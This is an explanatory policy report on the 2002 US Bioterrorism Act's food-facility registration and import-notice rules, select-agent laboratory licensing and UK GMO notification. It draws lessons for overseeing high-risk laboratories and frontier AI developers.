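# Registration and Inspection of High-Risk Laboratories, and the Precedent of the 2002 US Food-Facility Rules

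## The 2002 Bioterrorism Act and the duties it imposed

The *Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002* (the Bioterrorism Act) placed new duties on premises where food is made or stored and on laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens or toxins. Food businesses had to register with the government, give notice of imports before they arrived and keep records that officials could read if they suspected a serious danger. Laboratories had to obtain approval before they could hold certain organisms, submit the names of their staff for background checks and admit inspectors. Because it imposed lighter duties on food businesses and heavier ones on laboratories, the Act is a useful starting point for anyone who wants to oversee other high-risk research, whether in biology or artificial intelligence.

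### From the anthrax letters to the Act

A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, letters containing anthrax spores began to pass through the US mail. The first wave targeted news organisations in New York and Florida, and the second targeted two US senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) counts 22 cases of anthrax between 4 October and 20 November, half of them from inhaled spores. Five people died, two of whom had no known contact with any place that had handled contaminated mail. About 32,000 people began taking antibiotics as a precaution.

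Investigators soon identified the bacteria as the Ames strain, which scientists had first isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981. An army research institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, received the strain, and laboratories around the world acquired it over the years. Investigators needed to know which laboratories had it, but the federal government had never systematically collected that information, according to the same review by the National Academies, the Council's parent body. In November 2001 an FBI official told senators that the bureau did not know how many American laboratories could produce anthrax of the quality in the letters, the Los Angeles Times (2001) reported. The FBI had to build its own collection by subpoena, eventually obtaining 1,070 samples from 20 laboratories, three of them abroad.

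In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with links to white supremacist groups, ordered plague bacteria from a legitimate supplier. No law barred him from possessing them, so prosecutors charged him only with mail fraud, according to an October 2001 report in the Los Angeles Times. Congress responded in 1996 with controls on the transfer of dangerous pathogens, but a laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped any could remain unknown to the government.

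The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army institute, had acted alone. He had died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and the National Research Council took no position on his guilt. If the finding is right, a register of anthrax holders would have sped up the search for the source but would not have prevented the crime, since the government did not need a register to know that its own army institute held anthrax.

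Congress still moved fast. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House of Representatives passed its bill by 418 votes to 2 on 12 December 2001, a day after two members introduced it. In May 2002, the final text passed the House by 425 to 1 and the Senate by 98 to 0. President George W. Bush signed the Act on 12 June. In his *Remarks on Signing the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act* (2002), he promised better inspection of food at the ports and new authority to track biological materials anywhere in the country.

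Nobody had attacked the food supply that autumn. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees most American food, later explained its registration rule, it said the events of 11 September had shown a need to protect the country's infrastructure, including food. The food duties were therefore a precaution against a possible attack, whereas the laboratory duties closed a gap that investigators had just encountered. Not all scientists supported the laboratory rules. The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* describes a shift from an open research environment to one that excludes certain people by law, and reports concern that the background checks would discourage qualified researchers from useful work.

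### How the Act is laid out

The Act has five titles, and the duties relevant here are in Titles II and III. Title I covers public health preparedness and accounted for about two thirds of the $2.4 billion that Congress authorised for 2002. Title IV covers drinking water, and Title V covers drug-review fees and a few unrelated matters.

Title II covers laboratories. It requires the Secretary of Health and Human Services to keep a list of pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health, and the Secretary of Agriculture to keep a parallel list for threats to animals and plants. An organism or toxin on either list is called a select agent. Anyone who possesses, uses or transfers one must register, unless an exemption applies.

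Title III covers food, and four of its sections matter most. Each has its own trigger, the fact that brings a facility or activity under the rule.

| Section of Title III | What it provides | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 303, detention | FDA officers may hold food for up to 20 days, or 30 if they need the time to start legal action | Credible evidence or information that the food threatens serious harm or death |
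| 305, registration | Owners or operators give the FDA the name and address of each facility | Making, processing, packing or holding food for consumption in the United States |
| 306, records | The FDA may require businesses to record where food came from and where it went next; officials may read and copy records | For keeping records, handling food; for reading them, a reasonable belief that food is adulterated and dangerous |
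| 307, prior notice | Importers announce each shipment before it arrives | Bringing food into the country or offering it for import |

Detention is the power to stop a food shipment. Registration, records and notice give officials the information they need to identify which shipment to stop.

These triggers cover many ordinary businesses. Farms, restaurants and shops are exempt from registration, but "food" includes alcoholic drinks. *The Bioterrorism Act and the Alcohol Beverage Industry*, guidance from TTB, the federal bureau that regulates alcohol, lists bonded wineries and microbreweries among the businesses the Act affects.

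### Four duties and what an authority learns from them

Registration is a duty to tell an authority that a facility or developer exists and what it does. The authority records this information but does not approve the facility or developer. A food registration gives the FDA a name, an address, the trade names in use and, where it asks, the broad category of food. The FDA can then find the facility in an emergency, send it a warning or plan a visit. It cannot tell from a registration whether the facility is clean, and its records omit businesses that failed to register, which may well include the ones it would most like to know about.

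Unlike registration, which covers a place, advance notice covers an activity. Under section 307, an importer must name the food, its manufacturer and shipper, the countries it comes from and the port where it will arrive. Officials can then decide before a shipment arrives whether to inspect it. This works only if someone reads the notice and is free to act on it, so Congress required a notice period at least as long as the government needs to receive, review and respond to the notice, with a ceiling of five days. The authority still has only the sender's own description, and a false notice is hard to tell from a true one until someone opens the container.

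Records inspection lets an authority read and copy documents that a business must keep, without having to examine its premises or goods. The records under section 306 allow officials to trace a dangerous food one step back to its supplier and one step forward to its buyer, then repeat the process at the next business. They show past events only as fully and honestly as the people who wrote them chose to. Section 306 does not extend to recipes, financial data, personnel data or research data. This exclusion matters little when investigating a cannery, but research and personnel records are nearly all that an investigator would want from a laboratory.

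On-site inspection is the power to enter premises and examine equipment, materials and practices, as a health inspector does when checking the temperature of a restaurant's refrigerator. It lets the authority compare what people have declared with what they are doing on the day of the visit. Inspectors cannot see what happened earlier or work that has moved to another building, and they may miss a problem if they do not understand the equipment. The FDA could already inspect food factories under older law, and the Bioterrorism Act extended those inspections to records once officials reasonably believed that a food was dangerous. Congress went further for laboratories, and the agriculture half of Title II lets the Secretary inspect anyone subject to the rules to check compliance, without any prior suspicion.

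The duties build on one another to some extent. An inspector needs a facility's address, and someone who has seen the machines that produced a set of records can judge those records more easily. But a legislature can adopt one duty without the rest.

### Licences, certificates and incident reports

The word "registration" causes a good deal of confusion here, because Congress used it in both titles for two different things.

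Title III uses "registration" in its ordinary sense. A food business submits its details, and the FDA must acknowledge them and assign a number. Congress added that nothing in the section authorises "an application, review, or licensing process." Officials hold food from an unregistered foreign facility at the port until the facility registers, but nobody has to judge whether the facility is safe.

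In Title II, "registration" means a licence, which is permission that someone must obtain before starting an activity and that an authority can refuse or withdraw. A laboratory that wants to hold a select agent must have a lawful purpose. The Attorney General checks the applicant, and the people who will handle the agent, against criminal, immigration and security databases. The Secretary may deny or revoke the registration, and the applicant may ask for a review of that decision. Anyone who knowingly possesses a select agent without the required registration faces up to five years in prison.

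Under a plain register, the business acts first and the authority may never form a view of it, whereas a licensing authority must decide before the business can act. It therefore needs criteria, staff who can apply them and a willingness to refuse, and it takes on some responsibility for the result. A proposal to "register" laboratories or AI companies could mean either, and their burdens and benefits differ so much that little can be concluded from the word alone. In what follows, "registration" means the duty to inform and "licence" means permission, whatever term a particular statute uses.

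Private certification differs in that the certifier's authority comes from a contract. A kosher agency, for example, sends its own inspector to a factory and lets the owner print the agency's symbol on the packet. The inspection may be stricter than any government inspection, but a factory that dislikes the verdict can do without the symbol or look for another certifier. The state may learn nothing from the inspection unless a law makes the certificate compulsory or requires the certifier to share its findings.

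Incident reporting, by contrast, begins after something has gone wrong. For example, a doctor who diagnoses measles must tell the health department. Title II requires a registered laboratory to promptly notify the authorities of the theft or loss of a select agent, and of any release beyond the containment area that meets criteria set by the Secretary. None of the four food sections above requires a business to report its own mishaps. Incident reports can teach an authority a great deal about how systems fail, but they depend on someone noticing the failure and being willing to admit it, and they come too late to prevent the worst failures.

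### The laboratories in question

Biologists grade laboratories by biosafety level, from 1 to 4. Each level combines working practices, safety equipment and building design, and the precautions become stricter as the number rises. Level 1 suits microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, while level 4 is for agents such as the Ebola virus. A high-containment laboratory is built to level 3 or 4.

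The levels began as guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, which set out four grades of containment for genetic engineering in 1976. Institutions that took NIH money for genetic engineering had to follow them. In 1984 the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, published a voluntary manual that applied the same idea to work with human pathogens. The National Academies judged that this approach had worked very well, with few infections among laboratory staff and no reports of danger to the public. That judgment deserves some caution, because the same account quotes the manual's statement that no national system existed for reporting such infections and that the evidence was anecdotal.

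Biosafety levels apply to laboratories, while the term "select agent" applies to the materials they hold, so a high-containment laboratory can fall outside Title II. Tuberculosis research, for instance, often requires biosafety level 3, although the bacterium is not a select agent.

Artificial intelligence has no long-settled equivalent of either scheme. The companies of most concern are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law that regulates them sets its own criteria for which developers it covers, and a common criterion is the amount of computing power used to train a model. Their equivalent of a laboratory is largely software running in data centres, so inspectors have no stored samples to count and no single building to visit.

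The food rules suit a hazard that officials can usually trace and stop after someone falls ill. Once the FDA reasonably believes a product is dangerous, it can use records to trace the product to a warehouse and detain what is left. People may die before then, but the remaining stock is no longer being distributed. A contagious pathogen that has escaped a laboratory keeps spreading during the investigation, and officials cannot detain copies of a stolen AI model that have already been shared. We therefore need evidence on which of these duties suit a laboratory whose worst accident or misuse could be catastrophic.

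## Registering food facilities

Section 305 of the Bioterrorism Act created a simple register of food businesses, which has run for more than twenty years. The FDA expected about 420,000 sites to register, half of them abroad. The register shows what an authority can learn by asking every business in an industry to register, and how hard it is to tell whether they all have.

### Who must register

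The owner, operator or agent in charge of any facility that makes, processes, packs or holds food for people or animals to eat in the United States must register it. The statute is section 350d of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, and the detailed rules are in *Registration of Food Facilities* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. A domestic facility must register even if its food never leaves the state. "Food" includes pet food, sweets, dietary supplements and live animals intended for eating, but not pesticides or materials that touch food, such as packaging.

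A facility is a place under one ownership. Adjoining buildings with the same owner can count as one facility, while two firms that share a building each have their own. Farms, restaurants and shops are exempt from registration, as are charities that feed people, fishing boats that do little more than catch and carry fish, and meat, poultry and egg plants that only the Department of Agriculture regulates. Private homes, municipal water systems and lorries carrying food in the ordinary course of business do not count as facilities.

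A foreign site need not register if another foreign site processes or packages the food further before export. For example, an Italian cannery that sells tomato paste to a French sauce-maker need not register, but the sauce-maker must if it ships to the United States. If the French firm only adds a label, both must register. A foreign site that registers must also name a US agent, who must live or have a place of business in the United States and be physically present there. A mailbox or an answering service does not qualify. The FDA normally calls the agent in an emergency, and it treats the agent's statements as the facility's own.

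### A form without a verdict

The first registration form was short. According to *What You Need to Know About Registration of Food Facilities* (2003), an FDA booklet for businesses, registrants had to give the facility's name, address, telephone number, emergency number, trade names and food categories, identify its owner or operator and any parent company, and certify that the information was true. Email addresses and the type of activity were optional then but are required now. Without the type of activity, the FDA could know that a site handled seafood but not whether it canned or only stored it.

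A business only had to submit a form to register. Registration was free, and a business that registered online received its number immediately. Officials returned paper forms that had omissions or errors, but they did not vet the business. The FDA told businesses that a number did not convey "approval or endorsement of the facility or its products", and the regulations still include that disclaimer. Under the original rule, registration did not expire, but a business had 60 days to report changes, or to cancel its registration if it closed or changed hands.

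The list is confidential. Congress exempted it from freedom-of-information requests, and the FDA left countries with fewer than ten registrations out of its published tables so that nobody could identify a particular site. This protects businesses from competitors and perhaps from saboteurs, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the list for gaps.

Failing to register, or to update or cancel a registration, is a prohibited act under federal food law. The government can ask a court for an order to stop the violation, or prosecute the people responsible. If food comes from an unregistered foreign site, officers can simply hold it at the port.

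### Three borderline sites

Retail establishments, defined as those whose direct sales to consumers exceed their sales to all other buyers, including cafés, are exempt from registration. A bakery that sells $600,000 worth of bread a year over its own counter and $400,000 worth to cafés is therefore exempt. If it then wins a $300,000 contract with a supermarket, it must register, even if its ovens, flour and staff stay the same.

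A vineyard that dries its own grapes and boxes them as raisins remains a farm, because the regulations allow farms to dry and package their crops. An orchard that slices its apples before drying them, and sells them to shops, has gone beyond farming, so it is classed as a "farm mixed-type facility" and must register.

Someone who makes jam at home and sells it to shops does not have to register, because a private residence is not a facility. If she moves production to a rented unit, she must register before she starts making jam there, even if her customers stay the same.

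None of these lines depends directly on how dangerous the food is. A hospital kitchen, which feeds people whom a contaminated meal could easily kill, counts as a restaurant and is exempt, while a warehouse full of sealed tins must register. The lines are easy to apply, because the baker needs only the year's accounts and the jam-maker needs only to know where she is working. They also suit a register meant for tracing food through the supply chain, because a wholesaler's mistake can reach many shops at once. An authority that wanted to find the most hazardous kitchens would need different lines.

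### The rush that did not come

The FDA published its rule on 10 October 2003 and opened the registration website six days later, leaving businesses eight weeks to meet the 12 December deadline. Food Engineering reported that Mark McClellan, then head of the agency, said the system would let 400,000 facilities register in 60 days. On 17 November, FoodNavigator-USA's *Countdown to bioterrorism rules* (2003) warned of chaos and reported that at least 90 per cent of facilities had not yet registered.

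The trade press report gave no source for its figure, but the FDA's own count a week later showed little more progress. CIDRAP News' *Food firms slow to register under new FDA security rules* (2003) reported that about 71,000 of an estimated 400,000 facilities had registered. FDA spokesman Sebastian Cianci said the computers could not take 300,000 registrations on 11 December, and conceded that some businesses might not have heard of the rule.

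Facilities that missed the deadline faced little immediate consequence, because the FDA had promised to spend the next four months mainly on education. By 17 September 2004 it had received 221,450 registrations, a little over half of what it expected. The FDA (2004) noted that the rate of registration had levelled off in mid-December, around when the deadline passed and the agency announced that it would enforce the rule gently. It hoped that it had overestimated the number of facilities, and that its leniency had not encouraged the rest to wait.

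Nobody had counted the facilities before, so nobody could tell which explanation was right. Before the deadline, Clay Detlefsen, a lawyer for the International Dairy Foods Association, had said the estimate might be too low "by a factor of 10", according to Food Engineering's *Tech update mandate looms for stringent record keeping*. He seems to have assumed that the rule would cover transport companies and makers of packaging and equipment, but the final version left out much of their business. The size of the gap therefore depended on how the rule defined a facility as well as on how many businesses obeyed.

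By 10 July 2008 the FDA had received 207,724 foreign registrations, close to the roughly 210,000 it had expected, but only 146,225 domestic ones, about 70 per cent of the expected number. Differences in enforcement may help explain the gap. The advance notice of each foreign shipment had to include the site's registration number, and goods could be stopped at the border if it was missing. An investigator who found an unregistered domestic site was to note the failure in a report, explain the rule to the manager and hand over a copy of the booklet. Legal action was possible if the failure continued or the food posed a serious threat.

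The difference suggests that a register fills up faster when businesses need a registration number to trade. The evidence is not conclusive, because both percentages rest on the same rough estimate, and some foreign firms may have registered just in case they found an American customer.

### How accurate the register proved

*FDA's Food Facility Registry* (2009), by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, is the most detailed test of the register. Investigators started with 83 facilities that were subject to registration. They had found these in an earlier exercise, in which they bought 40 food products, including milk, flour and tomatoes, and tried to trace each one back through the supply chain. They added 58 more by randomly picking up to three businesses that had received food from each of the 83.

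This gave them 141 domestic sites, and they reached managers at 130 of those sites by telephone between June and August 2008. They asked each manager for the facility's details and compared the answers with the register as it stood that February. Where the two differed, they asked why.

Seven of the 130 facilities had not registered. Five had never done so, and two had failed to register after a change of owner. Two more had failed to cancel an old registration. The larger problem was error, because 62 facilities, or 48 per cent, had inaccurate information in the register:

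| Problem in the register | Facilities (of 130) |
|---|---|
| Wrong contact details for the facility | 30 |
| Wrong emergency telephone number | 26 |
| Wrong details for the owner or operator | 20 |
| Wrong details for the parent company | 14 |
| More than one registration for the same site | 7 |

Some facilities had several of these problems at once. Another weakness was that the form made the name of an emergency contact optional. Twenty-three facilities had no valid name there, and 15 of those had listed someone who had left, changed jobs or was unknown to the manager.

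Most of this looks like neglect rather than concealment. Five managers did not know they had to register, and 62 did not know they had to report changes within 60 days. Sixteen of the 62 facilities with errors reported technical trouble with the website. In 2006 the FDA had checked 400 domestic facilities itself and found inaccurate emergency numbers, fax numbers or email addresses at 18.5 per cent of them. The Inspector General's much higher figure covers a different and mostly wider set of details, so the two figures do not show that the register had become worse.

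The Inspector General did not claim that the 130 facilities represented the whole industry. They were businesses that investigators could trace from ordinary groceries and whose managers answered the telephone. A firm hiding from the government or selling outside the usual channels would probably have been missed, so the finding that 5 per cent were unregistered is more likely to be too low than too high. On the other hand, a wrong digit in a parent company's telephone number counts as an error but might delay the FDA by only a few minutes.

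The report recommended regular re-registration, better electronic checks, more compulsory fields and more outreach to industry. It also recommended that the FDA consider seeking the power to charge a fee, which would deter duplicate entries, and to impose civil fines without first going to court. The FDA broadly agreed and said that bills before Congress would address many of the problems.

### What Congress added in 2011

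The Food Safety Modernization Act, which became law on 4 January 2011, changed the register in three main ways. First, registrations now lapse, and the FDA treats a facility as unregistered unless it renews between 1 October and 31 December of each even-numbered year. A business whose details have not changed can use a shorter process to confirm this. Renewal prompts managers to look at their entry, but a careless manager can confirm an old mistake.

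Second, each registration must contain an assurance that the FDA may inspect the facility "at the times and in the manner permitted" by food law. For domestic sites, this adds little to what the law already allowed. It may matter more for foreign sites, where American officials have no general right of entry. The same Act also set targets for how often the FDA must inspect, which made an accurate list of addresses more useful.

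The third change gave the FDA the power to suspend a facility's registration. To do so, the FDA must determine that there is a "reasonable probability" that the facility's food will kill or seriously harm people or animals. The facility must also either have created, caused or otherwise been responsible for the danger, or have packed, received or held the food and known, or had reason to know, of the danger.

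If salmonella from a dirty roaster contaminated a factory's peanut butter, and the danger met the test for suspension, the FDA could suspend the factory's registration for causing it. The FDA could also suspend the registration of a warehouse that kept the jars after reading a warning about them, but not that of a warehouse that had no reason to suspect a problem. Bad paperwork alone would not justify a suspension.

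While a facility's registration is suspended, nobody may import or export food from it or otherwise put its food on the American market. Because suspension is severe, Congress let only the FDA's commissioner make the decision and gave the business a right to an informal hearing within two business days, unless both sides agree on another time. If the suspension stands, the business must submit a plan to correct the problem. The FDA has 14 days to review the plan, unless it sets a different period.

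This made registration somewhat more like licensing. A food business still does not need permission to open, and the FDA must show a serious danger before it can suspend a facility. But the owner of a suspended facility must satisfy officials before trading again. Congress added an exception for reinstatement to the clause that ruled out licensing.

Congress did not adopt some of the Inspector General's other ideas. Registration remains free, and the regulations provide for court action rather than administrative fines against facilities that fail to comply. The FDA's *Amendments to Registration of Food Facilities* (2016) added the new duties to the regulations, although the renewal and inspection-assurance requirements had applied since 2011.

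The FDA later tightened its identity checks. Since October 2020, each site has had to supply a unique identifying number, and the FDA confirms a new registration only after verifying the number and matching its address to the one on the form. It also waits for a foreign site's US agent to confirm having agreed to the role. A business can therefore no longer register just by submitting a form, but the FDA still checks only its identity and location, not how safely it works. The Inspector General's error rates predate all these changes, so they are little evidence of the register's accuracy today.

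### What renewal did to the numbers

Before renewal began, the register mostly grew. Food Safety Magazine put the total at 275,000 in 2006, 360,000 in 2009 and 440,000 in 2012, above the FDA's original estimate. The total did not show full compliance, because the list had been accumulating closed businesses and duplicates for nine years. It fell sharply between 2012 and 2013, which the FDA attributed to facilities that failed to renew, according to Food Engineering's *FDA food facility registrations increased 24 percent throughout 2015*.

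The total has since tended to rise between renewals and fall after them. In the best-documented fall, at the end of 2020, it dropped by a quarter, according to Food Safety News' *Food facility registrations with FDA are down worldwide for 2021* (2021). By December 2021 it had recovered by 38,000, according to the FDA's *Food Facility Registration Statistics* (2021). The most recent dated total appears to be 200,773, from the July 2023 edition of the same FDA statistics.

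| Date | Domestic | Foreign | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September 2004 | 102,487 | 118,963 | 221,450 | FDA |
| 10 July 2008 | 146,225 | 207,724 | 353,949 | FDA |
| End of 2020, before removals | – | – | 241,567 | Food Safety News |
| January 2021, after removals | 80,935 | 101,212 | 182,147 | Food Safety News |
| 15 December 2021 | 93,284 | 127,302 | 220,586 | FDA |
| 5 July 2023 | 88,774 | 111,999 | 200,773 | FDA |

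The early and late rows are not strictly comparable because the FDA's figures for 2004 and 2008 count registrations received, while the later ones count facilities on the register at the time. In 2016, the FDA showed 300,539 facilities on its website but gave a total of 207,655 in answer to a freedom-of-information request. According to the trade site Bakenet, the FDA explained that the larger figure counted some sites several times because they carried out several activities. An undated FDA fact sheet lists 204,340 facilities for human food and 25,151 for animal food, and a site that handles both may be counted in each.

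A fall in registrations after renewal is good if the facilities removed have closed, but the totals don't show how many of them are still operating. Registrar Corp, a company that helps businesses register, told Food Safety News that many facilities learn of their removal only when officers detain a shipment at the border. The company profits from such worries, but the partial recovery during 2021 is consistent with its account, since some of those 38,000 were probably existing businesses that had forgotten to renew. A domestic firm that never imports or exports would not find out this way.

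Investigators also make some trips that don't result in an inspection. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has urged the FDA to reduce these "attempted inspections" of domestic facilities, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA's Food Safety Inspections Struggle Amid Staffing Shortfall*. Out-of-date addresses are one plausible cause.

In July 2026 the FDA (2026) warned that more businesses were registering when they did not need to, and noted that TikTok Shop and other online marketplaces were asking sellers for a copy of their registration or a certificate. The agency explained that unnecessary registrations divert staff from riskier sites, and that a seller who shares a registration number and PIN may allow a stranger to alter or cancel the registration. The marketplaces may be treating the number as a sign that a seller is legitimate, though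 the FDA has told businesses since 2003 that it is not an endorsement.

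## Advance notice of shipments and of laboratory work

The FDA can find a Thai cannery in its register, but it needs the advance notice required by section 307 of the Bioterrorism Act to know that a container of the cannery's tuna will reach Los Angeles on Thursday. British law requires similar notice from laboratories that work with genetically modified organisms.

### Who files and what the notice contains

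The rule covers food for people and animals, even if nobody will eat it in the United States. Its exemptions include food that travellers carry for their own use, homemade food sent as gifts, and the contents of diplomatic bags.

The FDA's *Prior Notice of Imported Food* (2008), the final version of the rule, allows anyone who knows the required facts to file notice. A customs broker often files for the importer. Brokers complained that they only pass on what their clients tell them. The FDA (2003) replied that the person who supplies the information is responsible for its accuracy, while the broker must take care to transmit it correctly.

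The U.S. Code requires the notice to give basic facts about the food and its route, name the grower if the sender knows it, and list any country that has refused the food, since a shipment refused elsewhere may deserve closer inspection. The regulations also require details such as the carrier, the importer and the final recipient.

Each notice also provides a small check on the register, because the FDA's computer can reject a notice if the registration number on it does not exist or does not match the manufacturer's name, city and country. A sender who does not have the number must give the manufacturer's full address and explain the omission.

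### How two hours became enough

The FDA first proposed that importers file notice by noon on the day before arrival. A lorry crossing just after midnight would have needed 12 hours' notice, and one crossing late the same day nearly 36. Some businesses wanted to send one annual report for repeated shipments instead, and others wanted to file only when they distributed the food inside the country.

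The FDA accepted neither idea, but it cut the lead time sharply and made it depend on how the food travels. The copy of the regulation on FindLaw, a legal reference site, still lists the same times. Customs has its own deadlines for information about cargo of all kinds, which it set in December 2003:

| How the food arrives | FDA minimum for food | Customs minimum for all cargo (2003) |
|---|---|---|
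| Road | 2 hours before arrival | 1 hour, or 30 minutes for members of a trusted-trader scheme |
| Rail | 4 hours before arrival | 2 hours |
| Air | 4 hours before arrival | 4 hours, or take-off for flights from nearby countries |
| Sea | 8 hours before arrival | 24 hours before loading at the foreign port |

Two agreements with customs allowed the FDA to shorten the notice period. Customs officers already worked at many ports where the FDA had no staff, and they agreed to examine food on its behalf, so the FDA no longer had to allow time for its inspectors to travel. Customs also agreed to adapt its computer system so that brokers could file food notices through it.

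The FDA considered setting different notice deadlines for perishable and durable food, but decided this would be too complicated because a lorry carrying both lettuce and tinned soup would have had two deadlines. It based the deadlines on the method of transport instead, which is easy to establish and affects how early the importer knows the details. A ship may be at sea for two weeks, so reviewers can put its notice aside while they deal with lorries.

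The notice period starts only when the FDA's computer confirms that the notice is complete. An importer who leaves out the product code has not yet given notice, however early they submitted the form. Businesses may file up to 15 days ahead on the FDA's website, or 30 days ahead through the customs system.

Importers later asked the FDA to match the shorter customs deadlines for road, rail and air, but none asked it to match the longer one for sea. The FDA checked its times against the notices it had handled between October 2004 and July 2005. It found that it had finished almost all its reviews before the food arrived, and that in the few other cases the food waited at the port. It concluded that the existing times closely matched what its staff needed, and that shorter ones would leave many more shipments waiting or let them in without a full review. The agency was assessing its own performance,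 but it used real notices, whereas in 2003 it had no experience to draw on.

### How officials screen the notices

A review centre works day and night. Software first checks that each notice meets the rules, then compares it with criteria for safety and security. The FDA (2026) processes more than 13 million shipments a year. Staff review about 80,000 of them, or roughly 0.6 per cent, and the software releases the rest automatically. In fiscal year 2005, the FDA expected about 9 million notices.

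Analysts write rules for the software, which scores each item in a shipment for risk and ranks it against the others. The system also compares names, telephone numbers and email addresses with information from the FBI, and a machine-learning tool now extracts such details from attached documents. If a notice looks odd, an analyst can consult other databases, contact the importer or have someone examine the food.

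According to *Prior Notice of Imported Food Clarified in FDA Guidance*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the FDA waits until a food shipment arrives to announce that it is refusing it, because an earlier announcement might prompt a dishonest importer to send the food by another route.

### Food that arrives without a notice

If nobody has filed an adequate notice, officials can refuse the food and hold it at the port. The importer cannot post a bond to take it away, and neither the FDA nor customs pays for storage or compensates anyone for food that spoils. The FDA must also check whether it has credible evidence that the unannounced food is dangerous.

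The importer can then file a proper notice or, within five days, ask the FDA to review whether the first one was adequate or necessary. Until 2025, importers had no deadline for refiling, and some sent one defective notice after another. The FDA said it had spent weeks or months reviewing these notices. Since October 2025, importers have had to refile within 10 days of the refusal or of the FDA's answer to a request for review. After that, the food can normally only be exported or destroyed.

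In 2004, while the FDA was enforcing the rule gently, some food still arrived without advance notice. By 2008 the FDA reported that very few shipments did. As with foreign registrations, the risk of losing a sale probably encouraged businesses to comply.

Prior notice works less well for food sent by mail. Customs holds a parcel without an adequate notice for 72 hours so that the FDA can inspect it, but the FDA generally takes no action over food that private individuals send each other. Even a commercial parcel with a proper notice can be hard to find, because the notice gives the expected date of posting but no tracking number. The FDA may therefore suspect a parcel but fail to stop it before the postal service delivers it. A new rule required tracking numbers from 1 October 2026. The FDA's *Prior Notice of Imported Foods* now tells businesses that the agency does not expect to receive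 the numbers until 1 May 2027, because people need more time to implement the computer changes.

### The lead-time condition

For notice to prevent harm, the lead time must be at least as long as the time officials need to screen the notice plus the time they need to intervene:

lead time ≥ screening time + intervention time

The minimum notice period that Congress set in section 307 follows the same logic.

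Suppose a lorry of frozen shrimp will reach the border at 2 p.m., and the FDA confirms the notice at noon. An analyst needs 75 minutes to decide that someone should examine the shrimp, and a customs officer at the crossing needs another 15 to prepare. Together they need 90 minutes, which leaves 30 to spare.

If no customs officer can do the inspection and an FDA inspector must drive for three hours, the total rises to four hours and 15 minutes. Unless someone stops it, the lorry will have crossed the border more than two hours before the inspector arrives. Notice by noon the day before would have left enough time. The FDA could ask for less notice because the agreement with customs shortened the time needed to intervene.

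Officials need less advance notice if they can hold food at the border. When the FDA has credible evidence of a serious danger and cannot examine the food straight away, it can ask customs to hold the food for up to 24 hours. The inspector can then make the three-hour drive while the lorry is parked, so the notice only has to give the analyst time to decide and to message the border. The importer bears the cost of the delay, so officials cannot use this power on every slightly unusual lorry.

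### Notice of work with modified organisms

Britain requires advance notice of "contained use", which means work with genetically modified organisms behind physical or other barriers that limit their contact with people and the environment. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, receives the notices and decides some of them jointly with government ministers.

A laboratory must first give notice of its premises. What it must do next depends on the risk of the work. Class 1 covers work of no or negligible risk, such as making a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* glow green, while a modified Ebola virus would belong in class 4. HSE's *What work with GMOs requires notification?* sets out the duties for microorganisms:

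| Class of work | First time at the premises | Later work there |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no or negligible risk | The notice of premises covers it; work may start once HSE acknowledges that notice | No further notice |
| 2, low risk | Notice; work may start 45 days after acknowledgement unless HSE objects | Notice; work may start on acknowledgement |
| 3 and 4, moderate and high risk | Notice and consent; HSE decides within 90 days of acknowledgement | Notice and consent; HSE decides within 45 days of acknowledgement |

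*The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014* require HSE to acknowledge a notice of class 2 work or above within 10 working days. The acknowledgement means only that the notice has arrived. A laboratory must also report later changes that affect the risk. The notice requirement applies only to genetic modification, so a hospital laboratory that grows an unmodified pathogen from a patient's sample does not have to give notice under these regulations, although other British rules apply to it.

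Suppose a university plans its first class 2 project, and specialists need 20 days to assess the notice and 14 more to arrange a visit. They can reach the laboratory 34 days after the acknowledgement, which is 11 days before work can start on day 45.

The university may start work on its second class 2 project as soon as HSE acknowledges the notice. If the specialists begin their assessment that day, they will arrive 34 days after work starts. Even if they begin when the notice arrives, and HSE takes its full 10 working days to acknowledge it, they will arrive about 20 days after work starts. The second notice fails the lead-time condition on these figures, though HSE could still send an instruction to stop as soon as the assessment was finished.

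Letting work begin before specialists have reviewed it may be a reasonable risk with a familiar laboratory and a microbe that seldom causes serious illness. If the specialists find a problem, the staff can stop the work and destroy the cultures. But if a researcher catches a dangerous contagious virus on the first day, it may have spread to other people by the time the specialists object several weeks later. Officials planning a notice requirement for any activity, including the training of an AI model, would have to consider both how long they need for review and what could go wrong before they could step in.

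### More notices than anyone can read

A common objection to advance notice is that officials will receive far more notices than they can read, and the food figures show that this is a real problem. Spending just five minutes on each of the 13 million notices would take more than a million hours a year, or about 600 people working 1,800 hours each. Fewer than 50 people could spend an hour on each of the 80,000 notices that staff actually review. By sorting notices by risk, the FDA can give more attention to the few that seem to need it.

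How well screening works depends on whether the notices contain signs of danger. They often do for ordinary contamination, because a factory that has shipped salmonella before may do so again. But the FDA's *Division of Food Defense Targeting (Prior Notice)* lists assessing the risk of intentional contamination as the screening unit's first task. Someone who poisons food can describe it as an ordinary shipment from a reputable exporter. Such attacks are also rare, so analysts have few past cases to learn from. Information from the FBI may help with known suspects, and random checks on low-scoring notices would give some idea of what the software misses. The published figures show that the FDA can handle the volume of notices, but not how many dangerous shipments it would catch.

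In Britain, a laboratory assesses the risk of its own work, takes advice from a safety committee and assigns the work a class before sending any notice. This saves officials from reading about thousands of harmless experiments. But a laboratory that mistakenly puts a project in class 1 may never send the notice that would reveal the error, so inspectors would have to find it on a visit.

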